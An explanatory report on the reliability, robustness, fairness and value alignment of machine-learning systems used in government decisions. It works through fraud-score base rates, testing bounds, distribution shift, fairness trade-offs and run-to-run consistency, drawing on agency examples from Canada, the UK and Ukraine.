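# Can machine-learning systems be trusted with public decisions? The evidence on reliability, changed conditions and values

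## Public decisions, learned systems and what it means to trust them

A learned system is software whose developers fit its behaviour to data instead of writing rules for it. Governments use such systems to score benefit claims for fraud risk, sort visa applications, summarise thousands of consultation responses and, more recently, complete small transactions such as issuing a certificate. Many of these uses contribute to public decisions, meaning decisions by or for a public body that affect people's rights, benefits, safety or shared resources.

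Government use of AI is already common. The US federal inventory for 2025 lists 3,611 uses of AI at 56 agencies, up from 1,757 a year earlier, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Agencies classed 445 of them as "high-impact" under federal rules. The inventory leaves out the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, and it includes projects not yet in use. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reports that agencies had deployed or piloted 1,818. However, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which analysed 200 government uses across its member countries and beyond, reports that few projects undergo rigorous evaluation or comparison with alternatives.

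### Learned systems and fixed rules

Much government automation does not use machine learning. In a rules-based system, people write "if-then" statements and the software applies them, as OECD's *How artificial intelligence is accelerating the digital government journey* explains. A machine-learning system instead derives its patterns from past data.

Canada's immigration department (IRCC) uses both types of system, and its *Uses of technology across the department* shows which processes use each. For work permit extensions, software approves the eligibility of routine applications using rules that officers wrote. For visitor visas from abroad, it does the same using rules that come partly from machine learning, though an applicant would see no difference. The most heavily automated process on the list is the electronic travel authorisation, where software can give final approval without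 an officer, and it uses only officer-written rules. "Automated" and "learned" are therefore separate properties, and a scandal about one is weak evidence about the other. If a written rule gives a bad result, someone can find the rule and ask who wrote it, whereas the cause of a learned system's bad result may lie in old case files that nobody has looked at for years.

### Scores, language models and agents

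Three kinds of learned system matter most here. A risk score is a number, usually the probability that a case will turn out a certain way. A language model is a system trained on very large amounts of text, which agencies use mainly to classify, summarise or draft documents. An agent is a language model connected to other software so that it can look up a record, file a form or issue a document.

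Agents are the newest of these systems in government. Ukraine's Diia.AI, which runs on Google's Gemini model, issues residency certificates in a chat. *Diia.AI on mobile* (Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine, 2026) describes it as still in open beta. By March 2026 it had over 200,000 users and had issued about 6,000 certificates (RBC-Ukraine, *Ukraine eyes AI agents that offer government services to citizens automatically*). Abu Dhabi's service platform renews some licences before anyone asks, according to the state news agency (WAM, *UAE harnesses AI to deliver proactive, autonomous government services*, 2026).

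Tasks like these need little judgement, since a person is either registered at an address or not. The harder problem is how much authority an agent should have. Amy Gleason, administrator of the US DOGE Service, a federal technology office, points out in MeriTalk's *Gleason Envisions AI Agent-Assisted Government Services* that an agent with someone's login may have all of that person's access, even if the person wanted help with only a few tasks.

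### Deciding, recommending, supplying evidence

What a system's errors can do depends heavily on its role in the decision.

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) uses a tool to process applications for a visitor record, a document that lets a visitor extend a stay in Canada. According to IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications*, the tool separates routine applications from complex ones and approves the eligibility of the routine ones. Complex applications go to an officer. In every case, an officer then runs the security and criminal checks and makes the final decision, and can overturn the tool's approval. The tool never refuses an application, and according to IRCC's *Question Period Note*, neither do any of the department's other AI-enabled tools. The tool therefore makes only part of the decision, and can only decide in the applicant's favour.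 The state bears the consequences of a mistaken approval, while the applicant's main risk is a longer wait if the tool sorts a simple case as complex.

**Recommending.** New claimants of Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit, can request an advance to cover costs before their first payment. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a model to estimate the probability that a request is fraudulent, and refers high-risk requests to a member of staff, who approves or declines them. Staff do not see the score and cannot tell whether the model produced a referral, because DWP mixes in a random control group. This guards against automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion without enough checking. But DWP also mentions requests that are "approved automatically". It seems that nobody reviews a request unless the model or another control picks it out, so recommending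 some cases for review in practice also decides that others will not be examined.

Consult, a British government tool, supplies evidence for policy decisions by analysing replies to public consultations. It finds common themes, officials edit the list, and a language model then assigns each reply to one or more themes. DSIT, the UK science and technology department, correctly states that the tool makes no policy decisions. The tool can still affect them, because an argument it misses will not appear in the counts that officials read.

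### Four properties and the question of trust

Reliability is how consistently and predictably a system performs its task, not how often it is right on average. Two systems can both be right nine times in ten, while one fails only on a known type of case and the other fails anywhere. An agency can plan for the first system's failures. Consistency is narrower and means giving the same result when the same case is run again, which language models do not always do. Predictive multiplicity occurs when equally accurate models or settings give different answers on individual cases. If two fraud scores have identical error rates but flag different people, an agency cannot use accuracy to justify investigating one claimant and not another.

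Distributional robustness means still performing acceptably under distribution shift, which is a difference between the cases a system was built or tested on and the cases it is used on. Public bodies often face this shift because, as *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) observes, many lack the data or staff to build their own systems and have to use systems built for a different population. The paper's medical example is the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used hospital alert. When outside researchers tested it, it missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts on 18% of all hospitalised patients.

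Value alignment means that what a system in effect pursues or favours matches what those entitled to set its aims want. For a risk score, this depends largely on what the score predicts. Liu and colleagues describe health systems that wanted to find the patients in greatest medical need but used software that predicted future costs, because the data they had were billing records. Such a model can predict costs very accurately without measuring need. A mismatch is harder to spot in language models. The Institute for Government's *Policy making in the era of artificial intelligence* describes an official who uses a model to draft advice and does not notice that the draft prioritises some political principles over others. The minister then receives a recommendation based on assumptions that the minister rejects. The elected government is entitled to set the aims for ministerial advice, while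 whoever made the law on entitlement sets them for a benefit claim. A department's wish to save money does not override that law.

Assurance is the evidence, checks and responsibilities that justify relying on a system for a stated use. An assurance case is a written argument that the system is acceptable for that use, with evidence for each claim. The use must be stated because good results on consultation replies would be very little evidence that a system can handle medical files.

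People's trust in a system is an attitude, and it can be higher or lower than the evidence warrants. Often the people affected have almost no evidence to judge by. The Prince Albert Daily Herald's *Canada says a human always decides your visa* reports that applicants who face refusals or long delays often cannot find out whether automated sorting touched their case. IRCC keeps its rules internal to prevent fraud, and DWP withholds the design of its model, its training data and how often it runs. Both departments may have good reasons for secrecy, but it leaves claimants and applicants to judge the system by the department's reputation, which is a poor guide to a model's error rate.

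### Why most flags can be wrong

Any system that flags some cases and passes the rest can make two kinds of error. It can flag a case that should have passed, which is a false positive, or pass a case that it should have flagged, which is a false negative. The number of each depends on the system and on the base rate, the share of all cases that should be flagged.

Suppose an agency receives 100,000 claims, 2% of them fraudulent. Its score flags 80% of the fraudulent claims and clears 95% of the honest ones.

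| | Fraudulent | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,600 | 4,900 | 6,500 |
| Cleared | 400 | 93,100 | 93,500 |
| Total | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |

Of the 6,500 flags, 4,900 fall on honest claims, so about three flags in four are wrong. The reason is that honest claims outnumber fraudulent ones by 49 to 1, and 5% of a very large group is more than 80% of a small one. In general, if *p* is the base rate, *s* the share of fraud that the score catches and *c* the share of honest claims that it clears, the share of flags that are right is

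*sp* / (*sp* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*)),

which here is 0.016 / 0.065, or about 25%. With the same score and a base rate of 10%, 64% of flags would be right. At 0.5% it would be 7%. An agency that takes a score from a place with much fraud to a place with little can therefore get far worse flags even if *s* and *c* hold up perfectly.

Overall accuracy can mislead. The score in the example is right on 94.7% of claims, but a system that never flagged anyone would be right on 98%, because only 2% of claims are fraudulent. Discrimination and calibration are more useful measures. Discrimination, in the statistical sense, is a score's ability to rank true cases above others (unfair treatment is called bias here). The example discriminates well, since a flagged claim is about twelve times as likely to be fraudulent as a claim drawn at random. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the actual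 rate of being right. A calibrated score would give the flagged claims an average probability of fraud of about 25%, so an official who took "high risk" to mean "probably guilty" would be misreading it.

DWP's figures suggest that the example is plausible. The department paid £0.8bn in advances in 2024/25 and estimates fraud and error at between £0m and £60m, or at most 7.5% by value. It reports that its model is around three times more effective at finding fraud risk than the random control group. If 2% of requests in a random sample were fraudulent, a group with three times that rate would still be 94% honest. Even starting from 7.5%, more than three in four flagged requests would be honest. These estimates are rough because DWP gives the ratio but not the two rates behind it, and because the 7.5% includes error as well as fraud and is a share of money paid, while the ratio may be based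 on numbers of requests. Flagged requests that staff go on to approve take a median of one day longer, so a wrong flag does modest harm in this scheme. This share of wrong flags would be much harder to defend if a flag stopped payment until the claimant proved their innocence.

An agency can change the balance between the two kinds of error by moving the cut-off score for flagging a claim. A lower cut-off would catch some of the 400 missed frauds but flag more honest claimants on top of the 4,900. Statistics cannot determine the right cut-off, because it depends on how much harm each kind of error does and how many cases the staff can review.

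Filling in the table also requires knowing which claims really are fraudulent. In practice an agency scores the system's output against a reference label, which is usually a human coding or a later outcome. DWP's labels come from staff decisions, which can be wrong. An agency that investigates only flagged claims would never discover the 400. Researchers call this problem selective labels, meaning that earlier decisions determine which cases have known outcomes. DWP's random control group helps because it provides outcomes for requests that the model would have passed over.

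### The process already in place

Although three in four flags are wrong, whether the agency should drop the score depends on how it would make decisions otherwise. Liu and colleagues borrow the term "bureaucratic counterfactual" for this alternative, which is more often a mixture of written priorities, habit and individual discretion than a careful expert with unlimited time. Human decisions also contain what the OECD calls noise, unwanted variation that comes from things like mood or the time of day.

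The choice of comparison can change what a result means. Before the model, DWP required all Universal Credit claimants to attend a face-to-face appointment, where staff verified their circumstances before paying an advance. The threefold figure shows that the model beats random selection, but not whether it catches more fraud than the appointments did or how much it burdens claimants. The direct gains also look small. In a letter quoted in Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, the department's top official credits the model with about 7,000 rejected requests and under £5m saved over three years, and attributes much larger savings to other improvements in control.

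*Consult Evaluation* (2025) provides one of the few direct measurements of how much human reviewers differ. Incubator for AI, the government team that built Consult, tested the tool on replies to a DWP consultation about disability benefits. Two reviewers checked the tool's themes for each of 17,000 replies and ended up with identical themes on 65% of them. On a further 70,738 replies, a single reviewer left the tool's themes unchanged 73% of the time. The team concludes that the tool is at least as good as a human process.

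That claim goes further than the test's design allows. Reviewers saw the tool's answer first, a set-up that the UK government, in its test of another consultation tool, describes as "non-blind". They spent a median of 19 seconds on each reply, and leaving the boxes as they were was easiest. The comparison also favours the tool because two people who each change a shared starting point will tend to end up further from each other than from that starting point. The test does establish that human coders disagree on about a third of replies even when both begin from the same suggestion, so an agency that demanded 95% agreement from a machine would be holding it to a standard that its own staff do not meet.

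Comparing a machine with people can also make the machine look better than it is, because two processes with equal average error can do quite different damage. Different officials make different mistakes, and some of these offset one another across an office. A single model makes the same mistake in every similar case, which is why the OECD warns of errors at scale.

### How the kinds of evidence differ

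Liu and colleagues distinguish between a prediction, the decision someone makes with it, and the outcome for the person concerned. Evaluations often treat these three as one. An accurate prediction may change no decisions. In one large pilot they cite, caseworkers largely ignored a tool that suggested the best employment programme for each jobseeker. Most kinds of evidence cover only part of the path from prediction to outcome, and it makes sense to consider them roughly in order of how close they come to a real decision.

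Theory comes first because a proof about errors or fairness holds for every system that meets its assumptions, but an agency cannot use the proof to determine whether its own system meets them. Repeated tests are easy to run and reveal inconsistency, but they do not reveal errors that a system makes every time. Tests under changed conditions show how performance varies with the population, place or period, but only for the changes that somebody thought to try. Tests of values and honesty examine what a language model favours, usually with artificial questions, and they require a prior view of what it ought to favour.

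Randomised trials give a tool to some officials or cases at random, so researchers can attribute a difference in decisions, and sometimes in outcomes, to the tool, at least for that office and that version. Audits and pilots look at systems in ordinary use, often without a comparison group, and sometimes the developer runs them, as with Consult. Court judgments, inquiries and press investigations prove that a particular harm happened and often explain how, but they cannot give a rate because they don't cover the cases that went well. Surveys measure how much people trust a system but provide little evidence of whether it deserves that trust. Legal rules set out what an agency has to show before it relies on a system, and the agency would need the other kinds of evidence to show it.

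## What theory says can be proved about errors, new conditions and fairness

Suppose an agency runs a new system on 1,000 past cases, has staff check every answer and finds no mistake. A system that fails on one case in 500 would still produce this result about one time in seven. So the agency cannot conclude that its system never fails, or even that it fails on fewer than one case in 500, but it can calculate how high the failure rate could plausibly be.

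### Clean tests and rare failures

Let *p* be the true failure rate and *n* the number of tests. If the tests are independent of one another and representative of the cases the system will meet, the chance of seeing no failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper bound, the highest failure rate that would still leave a 5% chance of a clean run. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is very nearly

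3/*n*.

A thousand tests without a failure therefore support a claim that the failure rate is under 0.3%, and a claim that it is under 1 in 10,000 needs about 30,000 such tests. If one test fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, and the 1 in 10,000 claim needs about 47,000 tests.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this arithmetic to safety tests of language models. AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. A model that refuses every one of them could still give harmful answers to 0.57% of such requests. Suppose a developer claims that a new version has halved the harm rate, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. The old version would pass all 520 prompts with probability 59% and the new one with probability 77%, so a clean pass is weak evidence of the improvement. Kaur rightly does not dismiss such tests, since 299 prompts without a harmful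 answer are enough to support a claim that harm occurs less than once in 100 prompts.

Engineers have already faced this problem in aircraft software. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system that may fail with a probability of only one in a billion over a ten-hour flight. Running one copy until it failed would take over a million years on average, and running 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the drafters of IEC 61508, an international safety standard, recommend statistical testing for the most critical software even though they recognise that it can hardly demonstrate reliability this high.

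Public decisions rarely need a failure rate as low as one in a billion. They also come much more slowly than the ten or more inputs a second of a flight computer, which shortens the testing. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system with one input a month could reach the same standard in 16 days if each test takes a tenth of a second. But somebody also has to check whether each answer was correct, and in a benefits office that is nearly all the work. At the 19 seconds that reviewers typically spent on a consultation reply in the test of Consult, 30,000 checks would take about 160 hours. If a proper check takes an hour with a claimant's file, they would take one person about 18 years.

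Testers can easily violate both of the rule's conditions. An agency that rewords 300 past claims in 100 ways each has 30,000 tests, but if the system handles all versions of a claim alike, only 300 of them are independent and the bound is 1%, not 0.01%. Representativeness is harder to secure. Butler and Finelli point out that conventional software does not wear out. It is right or wrong on a given input, and failures are random only because the inputs are. A failure rate therefore depends on the stream of cases as much as on the program. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, add that nobody could yet use a program's reliability in one environment to predict its reliability in another. They note that the same operating system is far more reliable at some sites than at others.

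A developer who finds a failure will normally fix it, but the fix may introduce a new fault, so earlier clean tests are weaker evidence about the repaired system. Littlewood and Strigini also find that testing and repair have diminishing returns. In a command and control system they analyse, nearly twelve times as much testing and repair raised the average time to the next failure less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, so the remaining ones rarely cause failures and take longer to find.

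Suppliers may offer a track record instead of tests. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that, for someone who knows nothing else about the supplier's methods, the probability of success in the next project after *n* successes in *n* projects is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Eight successes in eight projects give 90%. Even this figure depends on the next project resembling the earlier ones, and they know of no convincing way to measure resemblance for software.

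An agency that takes a majority vote among several systems gains less if they tend to fail on the same cases. Suppose three language models each misread 5% of case files. If their mistakes are independent, two or more will misread the same file only 0.7% of the time. If all three misread the same files, the vote is still wrong on 5%, and the agency is paying for three systems with no fewer errors. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs and found that versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini's explanation is that some inputs are harder than others, so one version's failure on an input is evidence that the next version will fail there too. Language models trained on much the same text probably find many of the same inputs difficult. An official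 who checks a model's reading of an ambiguous file may find them difficult too.

The figures rise again if the agency wants a guarantee for each group of claimants, since a good average can hide a bad result for one group. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many checked answers are needed to certify systems that answer only when they seem reliable and pass other cases on. Suppose the agency wants to certify that at least 90% of the answers are right, and 95% actually are. For an 80% chance of obtaining one overall certificate, it needs 179 checked answers. For 50 groups at once, it needs 450 in each group, or 22,500 in all. If only 91% of the answers are right, so that the system barely meets the target, it needs 13,407 in each group.

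The results so far treat all failures alike. Developers may worry less about kinds of failure they have already seen, because they can fix those or plan for them. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) bounds the chance that the next case brings a kind of failure not yet seen. The classic estimate of this chance is the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of tests. If 1,000 tests turn up 12 kinds of failure that each occurred once, the chance of a new kind on the next case is about 1.2%. The paper's bound, unlike an ordinary 95% bound, stays valid however often the developer checks it. A team that recalculates an ordinary bound after every test and stops as soon as the figure looks good has many chances to get a low figure by luck.

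Even a valid bound leaves up to a 5% chance that the true rate is higher, and *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) argues that the law has to allow for this. It proposes a statistical certificate for regulators based on Hoeffding's inequality, a general-purpose bound that is much more cautious than the 3/*n* rule. Showing a rate under 1 in 10,000 with that inequality would take about 150 million clean tests. A regulator that doesn't specify the formula therefore leaves the amount of testing required largely undecided.

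None of these bounds covers how serious the failures are. A department that decides a million claims a year with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 will have about 100 failures a year, which could be anything from misspelt letters to stopped payments.

### What carries over to a new population

The 3/*n* rule no longer applies once the cases change. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, asked how well a classifier fitted to one population, the source, can perform in another, the target. Their best-known result covers classifiers that give yes-or-no answers. For any such rule *h*,

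target error of *h* ≤ source error of *h* + ½*d* + λ.

The agency or its supplier has already measured the source error. The term *d* measures how much the two populations differ for rules of the type in use. Two such rules may disagree more often in one population than in the other, and ½*d* is the largest gap between those frequencies over all pairs of rules. Estimating *d* requires a sample of cases from each population but not their outcomes. The term λ is the lowest total of source error and target error that any single rule of this type can achieve. If λ is small, one rule could work well in both populations.

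The proof compares *h* with that best shared rule, *h*\*. In the target, *h* can be wrong only where it disagrees with *h*\* or where *h*\* is also wrong. Their rate of disagreement is at most ½*d* higher in the target than in the source, and in the source they can disagree only where one of them is wrong. Combining these limits gives the bound.

With a source error of 5%, a ½*d* of 8 points and a λ of 4%, the target error is at most 17%. An agency can measure the 5% and estimate the 8 points, but it cannot measure λ without outcomes from the new population, which it does not have before it starts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), an account of deep-learning theory, points out that two target populations can contain identical-looking cases with different right answers. Outcomes from the source alone do not show which of the two a system is in, so nobody can guarantee low error in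 both. One recent response is to let the learning procedure reject a target sample instead of always returning a predictor.

The bound is also often loose, so the true error might be 6% when the bound is 17%. For very flexible systems, ½*d* can approach 100 points, because some pair of rules will agree almost everywhere in one population and disagree almost everywhere in the other. The bound is then still true, but too high to be useful. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) identifies a related problem in a later bound of the same family. If the new population includes kinds of people the old one lacked, there is no old relationship between their features and outcomes to compare with the new one, so the amount of change is undefined.

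Whether an agency can predict a score's error rate without new outcomes depends largely on what kind of change it faces. Under covariate shift, different people appear but the relationship between their features and outcomes stays the same. Suppose a score is wrong on 2% of simple claims and 20% of complex ones. Its overall error is 3.8% in an office where 90% of claims are simple, and 11% where half are. The agency can predict the 11% just by counting the claims of each type. Under conditional shift, the relationship itself changes. If parliament alters the earnings rules, a pattern of payments that used to indicate an overpayment may become lawful, and recounting old cases will not reveal the change.

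*Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) extends the counting method to data with selective labels. It gives each labelled case two weights. One is how much more common cases with its features are in the new population. The other is the inverse of the chance that a case like it received a label. If a type of claim is three times as common in the new district, and investigators in the old one checked one in five such claims, each checked claim counts fifteen times. The paper also adds a correction that makes the estimate less sensitive to errors in the weights. On intensive-care records, the resulting estimate came closer to the true error than those from methods that handled only the change in population or only the selective labels.

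Their result rests on four assumptions. First, every type of case had some chance of being labelled. Second, no type is vastly more common in the new population than in the old. Third, the relationship between features and outcomes is the same in both populations. Fourth, among cases with the same recorded features, earlier staff chose which to check as if at random. The last two cannot be tested directly from the data. If investigators picked files partly on unrecorded hunches, the calculation can give a precise but wrong answer. A random control group like the one DWP uses removes this problem within the population it covers, but it cannot show that features and outcomes are related in the same way in another population.

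Conformal prediction gives a guarantee that holds however bad the underlying model is, provided the cases are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. For example, a model might predict how many days a claim will take. Staff compare its predictions with the truth on 99 past claims, sort the errors by size and take the 90th smallest as a margin. For the next claim, they report the prediction plus or minus that margin. If the 100 claims are exchangeable, the new claim's error is equally likely to hold any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has at least a 90% chance of falling within the margin. A poor model produces wider margins.

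That argument depends on exchangeability. If the office changed its procedures after the 99th claim, the new claim is more likely to sit at one end of the ranking, and the 90% figure is no longer justified. Priye and colleagues mention conformal methods that reweight past cases to allow for covariate shift, but these require knowing how the population has changed. The guarantee is also only an average, so margins that always cover the truth for nine-tenths of claimants and never for the remaining tenth would satisfy it.

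### Equal accuracy, different answers

The fraud score in the previous section wrongly flagged 4,900 of 98,000 honest claims and missed 400 of 2,000 fraudulent ones. A second score could make the same number of each type of error but flag 4,900 different honest claimants. For 9,800 honest people, being flagged would then depend on which score the agency chose. Twenty such scores could together flag every honest claimant exactly once.

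Real scores overlap much more than this, because they are trained on similar data. The example shows only how little an accuracy figure tells us about individual results. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2020) proposes two measures of how far a given problem is from this extreme. Both compare a baseline model with its competitors, meaning models that are about as accurate. Discrepancy is the largest share of cases on which any single competitor disagrees with the baseline. Ambiguity is the share of cases on which at least one competitor disagrees with it. Among the twenty scores, discrepancy could be 10.6% and ambiguity 100%, so an agency that compared its score with only one alternative could badly underestimate how many people's results depend on the choice of score.

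In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour and colleagues retrained the same systems, changing only the random starting point. The resulting models did almost equally well on ordinary test data but differed when conditions changed, for instance on eye scans from a type of camera absent from the training data. The paper calls the cause underspecification, meaning that the training data and the test score do not determine a single model. This makes the transfer problem worse, because an agency that is satisfied with how a system behaves in a new district cannot assume that a retrained copy with the same test score will behave the same way there.

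In many problems, most people would get the same answer from any good model, so not every answer is arbitrary. An agency can find the other cases by training several models and seeing where they conflict, then send those cases to an official. It can also choose, among equally accurate models, one that burdens some group less. Neither step creates a correct answer for a contested case, and two officials may disagree about it just as the models do. How often answers conflict has to be measured, and researchers have done this for language models on parliamentary questions, among other tasks.

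### Fairness criteria that conflict

A further result concerns how errors fall on different groups. The previous section gave a formula for precision, the share of flags that are right. Rearranging it gives an identity that Chouldechova published in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017), amid a dispute over whether a score that American courts used to predict reoffending was biased against Black defendants. Write *p* for a group's base rate, *v* for precision and *m* for the miss rate, the share of true cases that the score fails to flag. Then

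false positive rate = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × [(1 − *v*)/*v*] × (1 − *m*).

The base rate, precision and miss rate together determine the false positive rate, so two groups with the same precision and miss rate but different base rates must have different false positive rates. For example, two groups of 3,000 claimants might have fraud rates of 20% and 10%, with a score that has a precision of 0.6 and a miss rate of 0.3 in both.

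| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims | 600 | 300 |
| Fraudulent claims flagged | 420 | 210 |
| Honest claims | 2,400 | 2,700 |
| Honest claims flagged | 280 | 140 |
| Precision | 60% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 11.7% | 5.2% |

Investigators find fraud equally often in flagged files from either group, but an honest person in group A is more than twice as likely to face an investigation as an honest person in group B. Both facts are about fairness, but the first concerns the people who were flagged and the second concerns all honest people, flagged or not.

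Making the false positive rates equal makes the groups unequal on another measure. The agency could loosen the score for group B until it wrongly flags 11.7% of honest people, as it does in group A. If it still catches 70% of the fraud in group B, precision there drops to 40%, and 175 more honest people are wrongly flagged. Or the agency could tighten the score for group A until the false positive rate matches group B's 5.2%. To keep precision at 60%, it would then catch only 31% of group A's fraud, compared with 70% of group B's.

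Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan reached a similar conclusion about probability scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). They considered three requirements: calibration within each group, the same average score in both groups for true cases, and the same average score in both groups for everyone else. All three can hold together only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates. They can approximately hold together only if one of those conditions is approximately met.

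The identity is arithmetic about flags, so it applies equally when a caseworker picks files by hand, and returning to manual selection does not avoid it. Concluding from these results that algorithms cannot be fair, as people sometimes do, therefore goes too far. The identity also does not favour one criterion over another. That choice depends on the harm a wrong flag does to an honest person and the harm a missed case does to everyone else. The officials who designed a welfare-fraud model in Amsterdam had to make it explicitly.

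The recorded base rates are more open to doubt than the algebra. If 20% of people in each group committed fraud, and investigators found every case in group A but only half of those in group B, the recorded rates would be 20% and 10%. An agency that accepted these records would then be justifying its different treatment of the two groups by a difference that its own past practice had created.

Fairness is also hard to measure in small groups. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, argues against calculating one figure per group and comparing it with a fixed threshold. In a group with 50 honest claimants, each wrong flag moves the false positive rate by two percentage points, so an apparent disparity may be noise, and a real one may go unnoticed. Ferrara proposes statistical tests that adapt to the size of the group and identify groups too small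 to support a conclusion either way. Groups of people who belong to several minorities at once may often be too small in this sense.

Disparities can also grow while the score stays the same. Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, study agencies that rank people into categories of need and help the top category first. Suppose two communities have 100 members each. The top category contains 30 people from the first community and 1 from the second, and the next category contains 40 and 49. With funds for 120 people, 70 members of the first community and 50 of the second get help, a ratio of 1.4 to 1. With funds for only 31, the ratio is 30 to 1, although the gap in percentage points grows only from 20 to 29. Moon and Guha prove that under strict ranking the relative disparity can grow without limit as resources shrink. An audit that approved the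 system when funds were ample may therefore offer little assurance after a budget cut, particularly if it reported only the gap in percentage points.

### One public, several rankings

Before a system can be aligned with anything, somebody has to choose between fairness criteria and make many other value choices. Asking the public may not settle these choices, because there may be no single answer to align the system to. Suppose a council asks residents what should count most on its housing list: time spent waiting, medical need or overcrowding. The residents fall into three equal groups.

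| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Waiting time | Medical need | Overcrowding |
| Group 2 | Medical need | Overcrowding | Waiting time |
| Group 3 | Overcrowding | Waiting time | Medical need |

Two of the three groups put waiting time above medical need, two put medical need above overcrowding, and two put overcrowding above waiting time. Each resident's ranking is coherent, but the majority's preferences form a cycle. If the council holds a vote between two criteria and then puts the winner against the third, the third always wins, so whoever sets the order of votes decides the result.

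Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the trouble extends beyond majority voting. He considered rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into one collective ranking. If such a rule respects unanimous preferences, and its ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two, then it makes one person a dictator. Arrow's theorem applies to rules that must handle every possible set of rankings, but real opinion is often more orderly. If the options lie along a line, such as budgets from smallest to largest, and everyone prefers options closer to their own favourite, majority preferences contain no cycle. A council would have to find out whether the public's views on a given question have such a structure.

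Developers of language models face this problem in practice. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, the developer fits a reward function to their choices, and the model is trained to produce answers with high reward. Conitzer and colleagues, in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), argue that this process already combines conflicting preferences and that developers should design it for that purpose, deciding explicitly whose views to collect, in what form, and which rule to use to combine them.

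*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2024) shows that when people with different values compare randomly chosen pairs of answers, the reward fitted by the usual method in effect ranks the answers by Borda count, even though nobody chose that rule. A Borda count orders options by how often they win across all comparisons. Suppose 51% of people rank three draft answers A, B, C and the other 49% rank them B, C, A. A majority prefers A to each of the others, but B wins about 75% of its comparisons and A only 51%, so training favours B. That result is defensible, since nobody ranks B last. But if the developer had never included C, A would have won, and hardly anyone outside the company would know which drafts were compared.

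*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge and colleagues, 2024) shows that when the reward has to be a weighted sum of an answer's features, standard fitting methods can rank an answer above one that everyone prefers to it. The paper also constructs alternative rules that avoid this. Arrow's theorem still applies to these rules, but they show that some methods of aggregation are plainly worse than others.

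Governments have never needed a single public ranking of options, and this is the best reply to the voting cycle. Legislatures vote under fixed rules of procedure, ministers decide within their powers, courts settle disputes about what a statute requires, and the losing side can try again at the next election. A decision reached in this way has authority even if another procedure would have produced a different one. A system that handles benefit claims should therefore be aligned with the law on entitlement, which is possible even when voters' preferences form a cycle.

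This reply works only where the law gives specific instructions. A statute may require a council to give priority to those in greatest need without fixing how many years of waiting equal one serious illness. An experienced housing officer could argue each case without settling that question, but a scoring system needs a number before it can rank applicants, and the developer will choose one if nobody with authority over the housing list does.

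## Tests that repeat, reword and rerun the same question

An agency can test a system's consistency by running the same case twice and comparing the results, even if it does not know the right answer. If the system approves a claim on Monday and refuses the identical claim on Tuesday, at least one result is wrong.

Language models often give different answers when the same question is rerun, even when their operators try to remove chance. A model writes its answer in small pieces and gives every possible next piece a probability. A setting called temperature controls how much chance affects the choice, and at zero the model always picks the most probable piece. But a busy server groups requests differently from a quiet one, so it may add the same numbers in a different order and round them slightly differently. If two pieces are almost equally probable, the rounding can change which one the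 model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ too.

In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) measured this variation on a task close to ordinary government work. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, sorted the same 1,200 questions to the British Prime Minister into 21 policy topics five times, with the same instructions and a temperature of zero. On average, any two runs disagreed on 2.8% of the questions, and 65 questions (5.4%) changed topic at least once.

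### What five runs can detect

The true share of unstable questions is probably higher than 5.4%. Suppose a system gives its usual answer to a certain case on 90% of runs. If the runs are independent, a five-run test will show only that answer, and so miss the instability, 59% of the time (0.9⁵). A tester would need 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one different answer. Five runs per case can show roughly how consistent a system is across many cases, but they cannot establish that its answer to any one claimant's case is stable.

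Researchers at Princeton University have built a much larger set of repeated tests for AI agents. For each task, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, calculate outcome consistency as

(2*p* − 1)²,

where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds exactly half the time. A task with *p* = 0.9 scores 0.64.

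Two agents with the same 90% accuracy can therefore score differently on this measure. An agent that always fails the same tenth of its tasks scores 1, while one that has a 90% chance of succeeding at each task scores 0.64.

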